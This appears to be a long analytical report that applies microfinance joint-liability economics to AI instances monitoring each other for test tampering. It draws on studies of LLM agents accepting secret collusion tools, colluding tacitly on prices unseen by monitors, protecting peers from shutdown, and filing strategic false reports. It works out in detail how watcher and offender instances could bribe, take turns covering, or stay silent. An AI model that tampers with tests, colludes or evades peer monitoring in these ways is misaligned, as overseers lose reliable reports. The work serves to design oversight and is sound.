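All the trials measured the effect of joint liability when the lender could see every default. The calculation that follows uses the example's assumptions and does not come from the lending literature. Suppose a watcher is certain that another member of its group has tampered with a test. If it reports, it earns R but still bears a fraction e of the shared penalty, so its payoff is R − eS. If it stays silent, the group pays only if the developer discovers the violation by its own means, which costs the watcher an average of dS. Leaving aside M, the penalty for silence, the watcher reports when

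R ≥ (e − d)S.

In lending, d is close to 1. If the neighbour bears the full penalty, e is also 1 and the right-hand side is close to zero. The neighbour will pay whether or not she reports, so even a small reward would be enough to persuade her to report.

In the example, d is 0.1. A watcher that bears the full shared penalty of 20 needs a reward of at least 18, so the reward of 40 is enough. But if the developer raises the shared penalty S above about 44, a reward of 40 is no longer enough, even for a watcher that is certain.

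Most watchers are uncertain, and they stop reporting sooner. If q is the probability that an accusation is true, and nobody pays the shared penalty when the developer refutes the report, the watcher reports when

q ≥ F / (F + R − (e − d)S).

Without a shared penalty, this is the threshold of one third from the original example. The table shows how the threshold changes when R is 40, F is 20 and d is 0.1.

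| Shared penalty S | Reporter pays all of it (e = 1) | Reporter pays half (e = 0.5) | Reporter is exempt (e = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 36% | 33% |
| 20 | 48% | 38% | 32% |
| 40 | 83% | 45% | 31% |
| 50 | Never reports | 50% | 31% |

A typical alarm in the example has a 46% chance of being true, which is too low for a watcher to report it if the watcher bears the full shared penalty of 20. Over 1,000 tasks, reporting every alarm would leave the watcher 70 points worse off than staying silent, whereas without the shared penalty it would be 650 points better off. Adding the penalty M for silence lowers the threshold for reporting to about 43%, just low enough for the watcher to report again.

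A larger shared penalty would make tampering profitable. With S at 50 and no exemption, watchers stay silent and the developer discovers only a tenth of violations. Even if the offender receives the shared penalty as well as its own, it gains 15 points from tampering and loses an average of only 10. With no shared penalty and watchers that report every alarm, it loses an average of 26 points.

Watchers might still report if they expected others to, because staying silent would then be less likely to spare them the penalty. With S at 50, a certain watcher would report if it thought there was at least an 11% chance that another member would, provided that the developer rewarded every correct report. But members who expect silence have a reason to stay silent too, and none of the roughly 1,200 agents on the Hugging Face message board alerted a human.

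Two findings are consistent with this reasoning, though neither tests it directly. Reporting declined in *Avalon-M1*, whose agents trained on collective rewards, but the study did not establish that the shared reward was the cause. *Loan Officers Impede Graduation from Microfinance* (Rigol and Roth, 2021) found that loan officers in Chile withheld endorsements of good borrowers when disclosing what they knew would cost them money. The officers withheld good news rather than evidence of misconduct, but they too had a financial reason not to share information their employer wanted.

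### Exempting the reporter

Setting e to zero removes the problem. The watcher then keeps its whole reward, and a shared penalty of any size makes silence slightly worse for it, because the developer may discover the violation anyway. The exemption also gives a member a reason to name a culprit just to escape the penalty, so checking reports becomes more important.

A less obvious drawback is that a watcher exempt from the shared penalty has no reason to prevent a violation. If it could talk another instance out of tampering without losing any points, it would earn nothing for doing so, while waiting for the violation and reporting it would earn 40 points. Even a watcher subject to the full shared penalty of 20 points would gain a net 20 by waiting.

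For a watcher that is certain to prefer prevention to reporting, and reporting to silence, the developer would need to set the reward between (e − d)S and eS. If e is 1 and S is 20, the range is 18 to 20 points. The penalty for silence widens it to 13 to 20, but uncertain watchers would need a reward above the minimum. A developer that doesn't know d precisely could easily miss such a narrow range.

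Rewarding prevention separately would be simpler, for example by giving credit for the loophole reports that *Reporting Tasks as Reward-Hackable* proposes. The developer could also require the advance approval that reduced risk-taking in the lending experiments. An instance that approved a forbidden change would be responsible for its own decision, so the developer could penalise that instance alone.

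Shared penalties are safer for failures that the developer will notice without a report, much as a lender notices a missed loan payment. If five instances write parts of a program and the finished program doesn't run, none of them can avoid the penalty by keeping quiet, so each has a reason to point out a faulty part early. If an instance rewrites a test, the developer may never find out, so it would be better to penalise only the offender, or at least to exempt any member that reports the rewrite.

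## Preventing side deals between watcher and offender

A *side deal* is an arrangement between instances to withhold or falsify a report, whether or not either gets something in return. A watcher exempt from the shared penalty keeps its whole reward, but the offender still has a reason to stop it from reporting. In the example, the offender loses 50 points if the watcher reports it, but has only a one-in-ten chance of losing them if the watcher stays silent. The offender would therefore put up to 45 points' worth of effort into keeping the watcher quiet.

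### Paying more than the bribe

In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole modelled a firm in which a worker can bribe a supervisor. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of something the worker wants to hide, such as that a job was easy and needed little effort. The supervisor can conceal this proof but cannot forge it. Tirole's remedy is to pay the supervisor at least as much for handing over the proof as the worker would pay to suppress it. This prevents the bribe, but at a cost to the employer.

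The altered test fits this model fairly well, because the watcher can point to the changed line in the log. But an instance may be the watcher on one task and the offender on the next, so instances are more like borrowers who guarantee each other's loans than like a supervisor and a worker.

### Borrowers who watch each other and collude

Laffont and Rey (2003), in *Moral Hazard, Collusion and Group Lending*, ask whether a lender still benefits from borrowers' knowledge of each other if the borrowers collude. Each borrower in their model decides whether to put in effort, which raises the chance of success. The borrowers have no collateral, so the lender can reward success but not punish failure.

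Suppose effort costs a borrower 10 and raises the chance of success from 60% to 90%. With an individual loan, the lender must let a successful borrower keep at least 10/0.3, or about 33, to make the effort worthwhile. A borrower who makes the effort then keeps 30 on average, a surplus of 20 over its cost. This surplus makes some worthwhile loans unprofitable for the lender.

| What the borrowers know and do | Surplus the lender must leave each borrower |
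|---|---|
| Cannot observe each other's effort | 20 |
| Observe each other and collude perfectly | 8 |
| Observe each other and do not collude | 0 |

If borrowers observe each other and do not collude, the lender can ask each one whether the other worked. It pays a borrower 10 if the partner says yes. A partner who says no receives 3, but has to pay back 4 if the accused borrower's project succeeds. On average, an accuser loses 0.6 if the accused borrower worked and gains 0.6 if not. Both borrowers therefore tell the truth, and the lender gets full effort without leaving them any surplus.

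Colluding borrowers could defeat this scheme by agreeing to slack and vouch for each other. The lender's best option is then to ask for no reports and pay the borrowers only if both projects succeed. If both work instead of slacking, the chance that both projects succeed rises from 36% to 81%, so paying each about 22 is enough to motivate them, and the surplus falls to 8. Laffont and Rey prove that no system of reports can improve on this contract when collusion is perfect, even if borrowers observe each other imperfectly or at moderate cost.

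Borrowers' knowledge of each other helps a lender even if they collude, though less than if they don't. A developer can't rely on rewarding AI instances for joint success, because a task looks successful when an instance has rewritten the test. The developer needs the instances to report one another, so it has to make collusion difficult.

### Close ties in Thai borrowing groups

Friends and relatives should find it easier than strangers to make side deals. Ahlin and Townsend (2006), in *Using Repayment Data to Test Across Models of Joint Liability Lending*, examined this with a 1997 survey of 262 groups that borrowed from a Thai government bank, focusing on the 219 groups with complete data. They counted a group as having repayment trouble if the bank had ever raised the group's interest rate as a penalty for late payment, which had happened to 27% of the groups.

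Groups were more likely to have had trouble if they had more relatives or if their unrelated members shared more with each other, for example by working for each other for free. Trouble was less common in villages where defaulters tended to lose access to credit from everyone.

Models of group lending differ on whether cooperation between borrowers improves repayment. In Stiglitz's model it does, because partners who decide together choose the safe project. But in other models that Ahlin and Townsend consider, partners who can make binding agreements use them to avoid punishing each other harshly, and they default more often. The Thai results mostly support the second kind of model. However, groups that made more of their farming decisions together repaid better, so cooperating on work may help even if cooperating on punishment does harm. A developer could therefore let instances discuss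 the code but not their reports.

In Peru, however, Karlan found that closer ties reduced default. Ahlin and Townsend suggest that a few ties may help and many may hurt. The Peruvian lender had grouped people who were mostly not close, while relatives made up nearly 60% of the average Thai group. *Microfinance in Rural and Urban Thailand* reports better repayment among borrowers with strong ties in another Thai programme, the Village Fund. Borrowers in Ahlin and Townsend's survey had also formed their own groups, so something other than their ties may explain why close-knit groups had trouble repaying.

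### The limits on the reward

The following derivation applies Tirole's idea to the running example and does not come from the literature. Suppose a watcher is certain that an instance has tampered with a test. If it reports, it earns R and the offender loses P. If it stays silent, it loses an average of dM and the offender loses an average of dP. Silence therefore saves the offender (1 − d)P, which is the most it would give up. Only the fraction k of that reaches the watcher, which needs at least R + dM. Silence is not worth buying if

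R + dM ≥ k(1 − d)P.

With the example's values, the right-hand side is 22.5 and dM is 5, so R has to be at least 17.5.

A large reward creates a different problem, because two instances could stage an offence to collect it. One tampers with a test, the other reports it, and they share the reward. The offender gains G and loses P, so it needs at least P − G from its partner. The most it can receive is kR. Staging an offence does not pay if

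kR < P − G.

The right-hand side is 35, so R must be below 70. The table shows the two limits converging as favours become more efficient.

| k | Lowest R that prevents bought silence | R at which staging starts to pay | Does the example's reward of 40 work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6.3 | 140 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 70 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 28.8 | 46.7 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 35.5 | 38.9 | No, staging pays |
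| 1 | 40 | 35 | No reward works |

The range disappears when k reaches about 0.94. At k = 1, the two instances can act as if they had a single score. They can work honestly and gain nothing extra, tamper and say nothing, or tamper and report it. To deter them, the developer has to make honest work better than a staged report, and a report better than silence. Honest work must then also be better than silent tampering, which gains the pair G and costs it an average of d(P + M). A workable reward therefore exists only if

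G ≤ d(P + M).

In the example, G is 15 and d(P + M) is 10, so the condition fails. The developer could satisfy it by raising d to 0.15 or M to 100, but then the pair would not gain from tampering even if neither instance ever reported. The developer's own discoveries would already deter tampering. This is consistent with Laffont and Rey's result that reports add nothing under perfect collusion.

Two complications change the limits. An offender could bribe a watcher in advance not to open the log. The developer could not show that the watcher had seen the evidence, so M would not apply and the minimum reward would rise from 17.5 to 22.5. Making an offer is also risky for the offender, because a watcher with only a vague suspicion would become much more certain if the instance it was watching offered it a favour to look away.

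Shared penalties make it much easier for an offender to bribe a watcher to stay silent. If the watcher and the offender each lose another 20 points when the developer establishes the violation, the minimum reward rises to 44.5, which is more than the example's 40. In a group of five, the other three members would also benefit from silence, and if they contributed to the bribe, the minimum would be 71.5.

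Taking turns is the most worrying complication. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* warns that agents might alternate between colluding and reporting to collect the rewards. Suppose two instances watch each other, and each tampers once and reports the other once. Each loses 35 points as the offender and earns 40 as the watcher, so it ends 5 points ahead. Each compensates the other in points, at full value, rather than through an inefficient favour, so the pair behaves as if k were 1 whatever its actual value. A developer should therefore avoid having two instances watch each other repeatedly.

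### Copies that value each other's success

Side deals don't require payment if the instances care about each other's scores. Suppose a watcher treats each point another instance gains or loses as a fraction w of a point of its own. Reporting is then worth R − wP to it, and silence is worth −dM − wdP. It reports if

R + dM ≥ w(1 − d)P.

This is the earlier condition with w in place of k. The condition for staging changes in the same way, because an offender that values its partner's reward at wR will tamper if wR exceeds P − G. Copies that value each other's points fully therefore behave like a pair with k = 1, and no reward keeps them honest in the example. They also exchange no favours or promises that the developer could detect.

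It is unclear how large w is for current models. The shutdown tests in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* suggest that w is sometimes above zero, as does the Hugging Face attack, in which some agents gave up their own tasks for others. But the critics in the shutdown tests earned nothing for an honest review, so the tests can't show how large a reward would have outweighed the critics' concern for the peer.

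If a developer trained watchers and the instances they watch on their combined score, it would also accidentally teach each to value the other's points as its own. Scoring the two separately avoids this.

Lowering the offender's penalty, P, would make a sympathetic watcher more willing to report, but it would also weaken the deterrent against staging. If P were 30 and k or w were 0.5, the reward, R, would have to be at least 8.5 and below 30, so the developer would have to lower R as well.

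### What agents do when they can collude

Most models accept a secret advantage when offered one. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) tested whether twelve models would accept secret help in games against other agents. One of the two games was Liar's Bar, a bluffing game in which players place cards face down and make claims about them, and only the next player may challenge a claim. The researchers offered each model a private channel to another player, or secret strategic hints for the two of them. They told the models that the tool was unfair to the other players, and there was no penalty for refusing it.

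Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. In Liar's Bar, partners received hints not to challenge each other, even when they suspected a bluff, which is much like a watcher agreeing not to report. In games between four small models, partners coordinated against the other players and pulled ahead.

Only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every unfair offer. When the researchers described the same tools neutrally, Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel 100% of the time and the hints 49%. Several newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same pattern. A developer that tested its watchers only with openly corrupt offers would therefore overestimate their resistance to side deals.

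Deception is normal in these games, and the models risked nothing by accepting, so acceptance rates may be lower in ordinary work. When the researchers removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, although it still always accepted the channel.

Secret alliances also needed a willing partner. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of hints, but only 3% of those offers led to an alliance, because it nearly always chose Claude as its partner and Claude refused. A few instances that decline side deals could therefore block many of them. However, an instance that declines a deal may still not report it, and the study did not test whether Claude would have told anyone about the invitations.

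Telling agents that someone is monitoring them may not help much. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes two copies of a small DeepSeek model that set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. The copies could not talk to each other, but their profits still reached 0.442 on a scale from 0 (full competition) to 1 (what a monopoly would earn).

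| What the researchers changed | Collusion score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.442 |
| Told the agents that their behaviour would be monitored | 0.278 |
| Told the agents that their thoughts would be monitored | 0.439 |
| Told the agents that both would be monitored | 0.278 |
| Added a "warden" agent that could fine them | 0.393 |

The margins of error were wide enough that even the drop to 0.278 is uncertain. When instructed to avoid collusion, the model set even higher prices and earned less, so it seems to have misinterpreted the instruction rather than followed it. The model has only 7 billion parameters, and GPT-5.4 followed such instructions better.

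The result is still relevant to a developer because no deal took place, and instances that watch each other could similarly drift into mutual silence without agreeing to it. Reading their reasoning might not reveal this. When the researchers altered the pricing model's internal activity to make it more or less collusive, other models that read its reasoning could not tell the difference.

### Deposits, collateral and late reports

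Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Secret*, tested a scheme that pays colluders to report each other. Each agent pays a deposit when it joins the system. An agent that reports its partners receives their deposits, but it must first put down a second deposit, which it loses if the report proves false. Only the first valid report earns a reward, and the reporter stays anonymous.

In one simulation, ten agents chose tasks from a shared pool and earned 100 for each. The simulation used Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Without deposits, all three models always colluded. In the most predictable setting, Gemini stopped colluding when the deposit reached 1,000. DeepSeek still colluded 63% of the time at that level and stopped at 2,000.

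The reward mattered as well as the penalty. With a deposit of 500, removing the reward raised GPT-5.4's collusion rate from 53% to 67%. Without a reward, DeepSeek colluded 53% of the time even when the deposit was 4,000. These models responded to the stated stakes, unlike the models in Wang and colleagues' exam, which kept answering however large the penalty. Models may consider stakes more when the choice is openly strategic. Other parts of the simulation are less informative because the researchers decided in advance which agents would report.

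Liu and colleagues set the reporting deposit equal to each colluder's penalty. For a pair, that would be like setting both R and F at 50 in the example, so a watcher would report only if it was at least 50% sure. This threshold suits a colluder, who knows what happened, but it would stop a watcher from reporting the example's typical alarm, which has a 46% chance of being true.

Colluders can respond by demanding collateral from each other, which a member loses if it reports the rest. In the example, with R at 40, a watcher would keep to the side deal if reporting meant losing collateral worth more than 22.5 points. The developer could raise the reward to cover this loss, but that would make staging more attractive.

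Anonymity is the other defence, since colluders can't confiscate a defector's collateral if they don't know who defected. Without anonymity, DeepSeek's collusion rate at a deposit of 1,000 rose from 63% to 85%. Liu and colleagues calculate that colluders would have a one-in-ten chance of identifying the reporter among ten agents. This estimate seems too optimistic, because normally only the members of a secret deal would know enough to report it. In a deal between two instances, if one reported, the other would know who had done it.

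A reporter might also take its share of the gains before turning its partners in, so Liu and colleagues give no reward for a report that arrives after the damage has begun. This rule makes staging less attractive, because the offender no longer keeps its gain. But an offender reported early now loses that gain as well as facing the penalty, so it would offer more for silence. In the example, the lower limit on the reward rises from 17.5 to 25 and the upper limit from 70 to 100. At k = 1, the lower limit would be 55 and the upper limit 50, so still no reward would work.

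Denying every watcher the reward for a late report would do more harm than good. An instance can alter a test in a moment, and a watcher usually finds the change afterwards in the log. If a late report earned nothing, an offender could secure a watcher's silence with a favour worth just over 5 points to the watcher. The developer could instead deny the reward only to instances that took part in the violation. Other watchers could have a deadline that starts when they open the log, which would leave them little time to negotiate.

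### Immunity for the first to report

Competition authorities use a similar idea against cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree on prices. The first member to confess escapes punishment, so each member must worry that another will confess first. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* cites the European truck makers that the European Commission fined 2.93 billion euros in 2016. One of them, MAN, had revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros.

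The truck cartel case shows that a large enough saving can persuade an insider to talk. It is weaker evidence that immunity prevents collusion, because the cartel had already lasted a long time. Nobody can count the cartels that never formed or those that no member has reported.

In the example, suppose that an offender has bribed a watcher and the developer offers immunity to whichever of them confesses first. An offender that confesses gives up the 15 points it gained but avoids the penalty of 50, so it would do better to confess if it thought the watcher was more than about 22% likely to report it. The watcher also has a reason to confess, since the developer could penalise it for its silence if the offender confessed first. Immunity could therefore break up deals between instances that distrust each other, but it would do little to break up deals between copies that value each other's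 success.

An offender that confesses should be immune from the penalty, but it should lose its gain from tampering and receive no reward. If it kept the gain, it could tamper at no risk. If it also earned the reward of 40 for confessing, tampering and then confessing would be more profitable than honest work.

Having more than one watcher creates a similar race, even if only the first report earns a reward. An offender caught by two watchers has to bribe both, because either could collect the 40 points. This lowers the minimum reward from 17.5 to about 6 when k is 0.5. When k is 1, the minimum falls from 40 to 17.5, which restores a workable range below the upper limit of 35. But if both watchers fully share the offender's aims, the minimum falls only to 35, which still leaves no workable range.

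### Anonymity and retaliation

An offender can also threaten the watcher, and may give up nothing if the threat succeeds. It could threaten to withhold help, break code the watcher depends on, or accuse it falsely. DeepSeek colluded more when reporters lost their anonymity, which suggests that models take such risks into account.

Hiding the reporter's name may not be enough, because the developer's response can reveal that someone reported. The economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel studied an offender that threatens to retaliate whenever the authorities intervene. They found that the authorities may have to sometimes intervene without a report and sometimes ignore one, so that an intervention is weaker evidence that someone reported.

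In the example, suppose the developer audits every reported task and a tenth of the others, and the offender retaliates after any audit. Reporting then raises the watcher's chance of retaliation from 10% to 100%. Leaving aside the penalty for silence, a reward of 40 outweighs a threatened loss of up to about 44 points. If the developer audited half of the unreported tasks, the reward would outweigh a threatened loss of up to 80. Auditing only a fifth of the reported tasks would also protect the watcher against larger threats, and would take less work. But a reported offender would then lose an average of only 10 points, which is less than the 15 it gains.

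Hiding which instance is watching is easier. If ten instances have the relevant files in their context and any of them could be the watcher, an offender that wants revenge has at best a one-in-ten chance of guessing which one reported it. This works only if the report contains nothing that just one of them could have known. Liu and colleagues hide the reporter's identity even from the system's manager, but a developer has to know which watcher made a report to reward it and track its accuracy, so the developer can hide the watcher's identity only from the other instances.

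The developer could also compensate watchers that suffer retaliation. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* describes such a rule for pricing software. The platform gives extra revenue to the first seller to abandon a collusive price, but only if the others then cut their own prices to punish it. In theory, this makes sellers compete to defect first, and the platform never has to pay. A developer could restore the points a watcher lost because others refused to work with it, but it would have to verify claims of retaliation too.

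### Rotation and limits on contact

Many regulators rotate their staff so that inspectors don't grow too close to the companies they inspect. Rotating watchers would prevent two instances from taking turns covering for each other, because neither could rely on the other to return the favour. If the developer draws each watcher at random from ten nearby instances, an offender has only about a 10% chance of being assigned to watch its current watcher's next task, so its promise to stay silent in return is worth little.

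The developer can strengthen rotation by choosing the watcher only after the work is finished. An instance that planned to tamper would not know beforehand which of the ten to approach, and any instance it approached could report the plan. But a watcher chosen afterwards can't prevent the violation. Rotation also doesn't help against copies that share an aim, since a new copy would protect the offender for the same reason as the old one.

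Limiting contact makes favours harder to arrange and so lowers k. A watcher needs to read the log but doesn't need to talk to the instance it is watching, and neither needs to be able to take over the other's work. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* suggests restricting messages between agents to what the task requires, and changing agents' names so that they can't form lasting partnerships. It also warns that such restrictions can hinder legitimate cooperation, and that agents may coordinate in other ways, such as through the timing of their actions.

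Instances that work on one program need to coordinate, so a complete ban on messages would hinder their work. A more practical arrangement would let them discuss the shared code freely but keep monitoring separate. Each watcher would read the log in a new context, without a channel to the offender, and send its report only to the developer. The offender writes much of the log, so it could still leave an appeal or an offer there for the watcher. The developer could tell watchers to report such messages and reward them for doing so even if they find no other violation.

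## Preventing false accusations and scapegoating

A reward large enough to outweigh a bribe also makes false accusations more tempting. A watcher may *over-report*, accusing others more often than its evidence warrants. It may also join in *scapegoating*, where a group blames an innocent or minor party so that the others escape a penalty. Lenders rarely worry about false accusations of default, because their own records show who has paid. Their experience is more useful for learning whether group members punish only those who deserve it.

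### Punishment in loan groups

In *Pay, peek, punish?*, Czura (2014) had 105 borrowers from a lender in the Indian state of Bihar play a game about a shared loan. Each player in a pair borrowed 100 rupees for a project that had a five-in-six chance of returning 250 rupees and otherwise returned 10. Each owed 120 rupees, but if only one of them repaid, she had to pay the full 240. A partner who defaulted might have been unlucky, or might have had the money and kept it.

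In some sessions, a borrower could spend 10 rupees to take 20 from a partner who defaulted. The partners played only once and anonymously, so punishing brought the punisher no benefit, but 87% still chose to do it. Among borrowers who could also pay to see how the partner's project had gone, 88% would punish without knowing the reason for the default, 82% would punish bad luck and 78% would punish a deliberate default. These differences were not statistically significant, so most borrowers were as willing to punish a partner for bad luck as for defaulting deliberately.

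Czura's figures describe what borrowers said they would do in each case, not punishments they carried out. But the choices could affect the borrowers' earnings, which averaged more than a day's wage, and people tend to punish less when they decide in advance than when they react to a real event.

The option to punish had no detectable effect on repayment, which was already high. Czura favors the lender's training as the explanation for the punishment. Members recited a pledge at every weekly meeting and may have come to believe that a good borrower disciplines others. A developer that trains its watchers to be vigilant could similarly end up with watchers that report any bad result, whatever caused it. The developer can reduce this risk by requiring every report to name the rule and the log entry that shows the violation.

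Accounts from Bangladesh describe much harsher punishments. Ghatak and Guinnane cite a study of BRAC, a large development organisation, in which group members seized defaulters' livestock and household goods. One group tore down a woman's house because she had not repaid her loan. Rahman, in *Micro-credit initiatives for equitable and sustainable development*, found that Grameen Bank staff and group members in one village put borrowers under intense pressure to pay on time. Montgomery (1996), in *Disciplining or protecting the poor?*, uses cases from Bangladesh and Sri Lanka to argue that such pressure causes unnecessary social harm, and that lenders could avoid this harm with more flexible repayment schedules.

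The borrowers in these accounts had defaulted, so the accusations were true, but losing a house is far out of proportion to an unpaid small loan. It is unclear how common such cases were. Czura calls the field evidence anecdotal because punishment within groups is hard to observe.

Neighbours can also be too lenient. Cooperatives modelled on the German ones opened in Ireland from 1894 and mostly failed. Some observers blamed people's reluctance to press their neighbours for money. Timothy O'Herlihy, a former cooperative secretary, suggested that each cooperative should cover a larger area, so that outsiders could take the blame for harsh decisions. Ghatak and Guinnane object that this would lose what neighbours know about each other. A developer can avoid that loss by letting nearby instances supply the evidence while someone outside the group decides the penalty.

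### Agents that accuse their rivals

AI agents make false accusations when they gain from them. Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, showed this in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, using three simulated environments, each with its own rules. In the first, agents advertise products on social media, and 64 simulated users vote for the posts they prefer. In the second, pairs of chatbots answer the same request, and five simulated users choose the better answer. In the third, agents fish in a shared lake that starts with 3,000 fish. After each round, the remaining fish breed, but if fewer than 100 are left, the fishery collapses and nobody earns anything more.

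Half the agents in each simulation were good, meaning they were set up to follow the rules, and half were bad. Any agent could report any other. Penalized agents were removed and earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

Ye and Steinhardt created bad agents in two ways. They fine-tuned some on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. They gave others one of three prompts. The mildest told the agent to win at all costs, the next hinted that it could use the enforcement system to eliminate competitors, and the last told it outright to file reports for that purpose.

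The fine-tuned bad agents broke the rules more often than the good ones. In the advertising and chatbot simulations, they also filed a much higher proportion of false reports, without being trained or told to. One reported an agent whose product competed with its own, reasoning that "it's always good to eliminate competition". When any report led to removal, good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones.

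In the fishery, however, the same kind of bad agent filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to how much the reporter gains from removing a rival. An honest advertiser or chatbot takes votes just as a dishonest one does, so removing either helps the reporter. In the fishery, removing an agent that catches 100 fish a round saves ten times as many fish as removing one that catches 10. The reporter therefore usually gains most by removing an agent that is overfishing, and thus breaking the rules.

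Unlike the fine-tuned agents, agents that were only prompted to win at all costs also filed false reports in the fishery, so many that the simulation collapsed within three rounds. Ye and Steinhardt take this contrast as further evidence that the fine-tuned agents chose their targets strategically.

That conclusion is plausible but not certain. The false-report rate did not rise with the number of competitors, which could mean that the agents weren't sophisticated enough to adjust. In the chatbot simulation, agents rarely considered reporting, so the researchers added a reminder to think about their place on the leaderboard and whether their last opponent had broken a rule. Pairing these thoughts may have encouraged some of the false reports, but it can't explain those in the advertising simulation, which had no such reminder.

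A developer can remove much of this motive by not ranking instances against each other and not giving an accuser the accused instance's work. In the example of the altered test, each instance fixes its own bug, so a false accuser gains nothing from getting another instance into trouble except the reward for the report.

### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt then kept the penalty the same and varied the rule for deciding which agents to remove. The simplest rule, *Naive*, removes every agent that anyone reports.

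*Checked* has a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, review the accused agent's last three rounds and the reporter's stated reason. It removes the accused only if the model finds a clear violation. A false reporter loses nothing and can try again next round, so *Backfire* removes the reporter whenever the check rejects a report.

*RepVote* gives each agent a reputation. If the check has upheld t of an agent's reports and rejected f of them, its reputation is

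(2 + t) / (3 + t + f).

A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused, and a check takes place only when that score reaches 2/3. The result changes the reputation of every agent that contributed a report, and the suspicion score returns to zero. A new agent can therefore trigger a check with one report, but an agent with a bad record needs other agents to report the same target or has to repeat its accusation.

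*EscRepVote* makes each false report cost more than the one before. Reputation becomes

(2 + t) / (3 + t + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f)).

Suppose a new agent files one false report. Under RepVote its reputation falls from 2/3 to 2/4, and two true reports bring it back to 4/6. Under EscRepVote it falls to 2/6, and the agent needs six true reports to get back to 8/12. The table continues the calculation.

| False reports | RepVote: reputation with no true reports | RepVote: true reports needed to recover | EscRepVote: reputation with no true reports | EscRepVote: true reports needed to recover |
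|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.33 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.17 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 6 | 0.10 | 36 |

The escalation in EscRepVote limits how far an agent can use true reports to offset false ones. Under RepVote, an agent filing 300 reports could make 100 of them false without its reputation ever dropping below the starting value, provided it filed enough true ones first. Under EscRepVote, it could file only 9 false ones.

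Ye and Steinhardt compared the five rules by tracking the share of rule-breakers and the share of compliant agents that each rule removed over time. They combined the two shares into a score, where 1 means no better than removing agents at random and higher is better. They tested every rule in 12 settings, pairing each of the three environments with four kinds of bad agent.

| Rule | Advertising, fine-tuned bad agents | Chatbots, fine-tuned bad agents | Fishery, fine-tuned bad agents | Lowest of 12 scores | Highest of 12 scores |
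|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 | 4.47 |

Even a weak checker helped, as Checked scored higher than Naive in 11 of 12 settings and tied in the other. Backfire had some of the best results and also the worst one. It scored 6.83 against chatbots explicitly instructed to abuse the reporting system, because they filed so many false reports that they got themselves removed. But it scored 0.72 against the fine-tuned chatbots, which is worse than random removal. Backfire gives the same penalty to a habitual liar, a good agent that makes one honest mistake, and a good agent whose true report the checker wrongly rejects.

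EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and never scored below 1.77. It also needed less checking than Checked in eight of the 12. Under EscRepVote, a false report never removes the reporter but reduces the weight of that agent's later reports. Bad agents are removed when others report them. Of the five rules, EscRepVote would be the best choice for a developer that doesn't know what kind of misbehaviour to expect.

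Small differences between the scores mean little. When Ye and Steinhardt changed the multiplier in the EscRepVote formula from 3 to 1, 5 or 7, the score in one chatbot setting varied between 3.13 and 6.61 with no clear pattern. They attribute this variation to chance.

Ye and Steinhardt also list broader limits. The environments are simplified, and their agents are either good or bad. A sophisticated agent might attack the checking model directly, for example by writing a report designed to mislead it, but the experiments didn't include such attacks. They also didn't vary how the system gathers evidence or what penalty it imposes. The mathematical analysis of reputation assumes a single agent that lies at a constant rate, so it doesn't cover agents that coordinate or adapt.

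### Reputation for watchers that make honest mistakes

EscRepVote would treat the honest watcher in the running example as a liar. After 1,000 tasks, that watcher has filed about 40 true reports and 47.5 false ones. Its reputation would be 0.46 under RepVote but only 0.01 under EscRepVote, and the developer would have stopped listening to it long before then. Backfire would be worse, since the watcher would have about a one in ten chance of surviving its first three reports.

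The good agents in the simulations filed few false reports, so escalating penalties rarely hurt them. A developer whose watchers look for rare violations needs a different standard. It could keep the RepVote formula but lower the reputation required for a check from 0.67 to about 0.4. The honest watcher's reputation would stay above that threshold on average. An instance that accused everyone would be right only 5% of the time, so its reputation would fall to about 0.05.

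The developer could also reserve the escalating penalty for reports with no basis in the log. An honest watcher that misreads a suspicious change can still point to the change, but an instance that invents an accusation usually can't point to anything, so the developer can be much more confident that it was lying.

### When naming an innocent instance pays

Joint liability gives a whole group a reason to lie. Suppose the developer discovers an altered test but can't tell which instance changed it, and announces that every member of the group will receive the shared penalty S unless somebody names the culprit. If nobody knows who did it, or those who know want to protect the offender, the group could name an innocent instance.

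The following condition comes from the example's rules and has no published source. Let v be the probability that the developer's check clears an innocent instance. If the check clears the accused, the accuser loses F, and the group still loses S. Naming an innocent then costs the accuser an average of v(S + F), while silence costs it S. Scapegoating therefore does not pay if

v ≥ S / (S + F).

With both S and F at 20, the check must clear at least half of the innocent instances that come before it. If the developer also rewards an accepted accusation with R, the accuser has more to gain, and the condition becomes

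v ≥ (R + S) / (R + S + F).

This is 60/80, or 75%. In general, if an accepted accusation improves the accuser's position by A points, v must be at least A / (A + F).

| Who accuses, and what it gains if the developer accepts the accusation | A | Lowest v that deters scapegoating |
|---|---|---|
| A member that escapes the shared penalty | 20 | 50% |
| A member that earns the reward, with no shared penalty | 40 | 67% |
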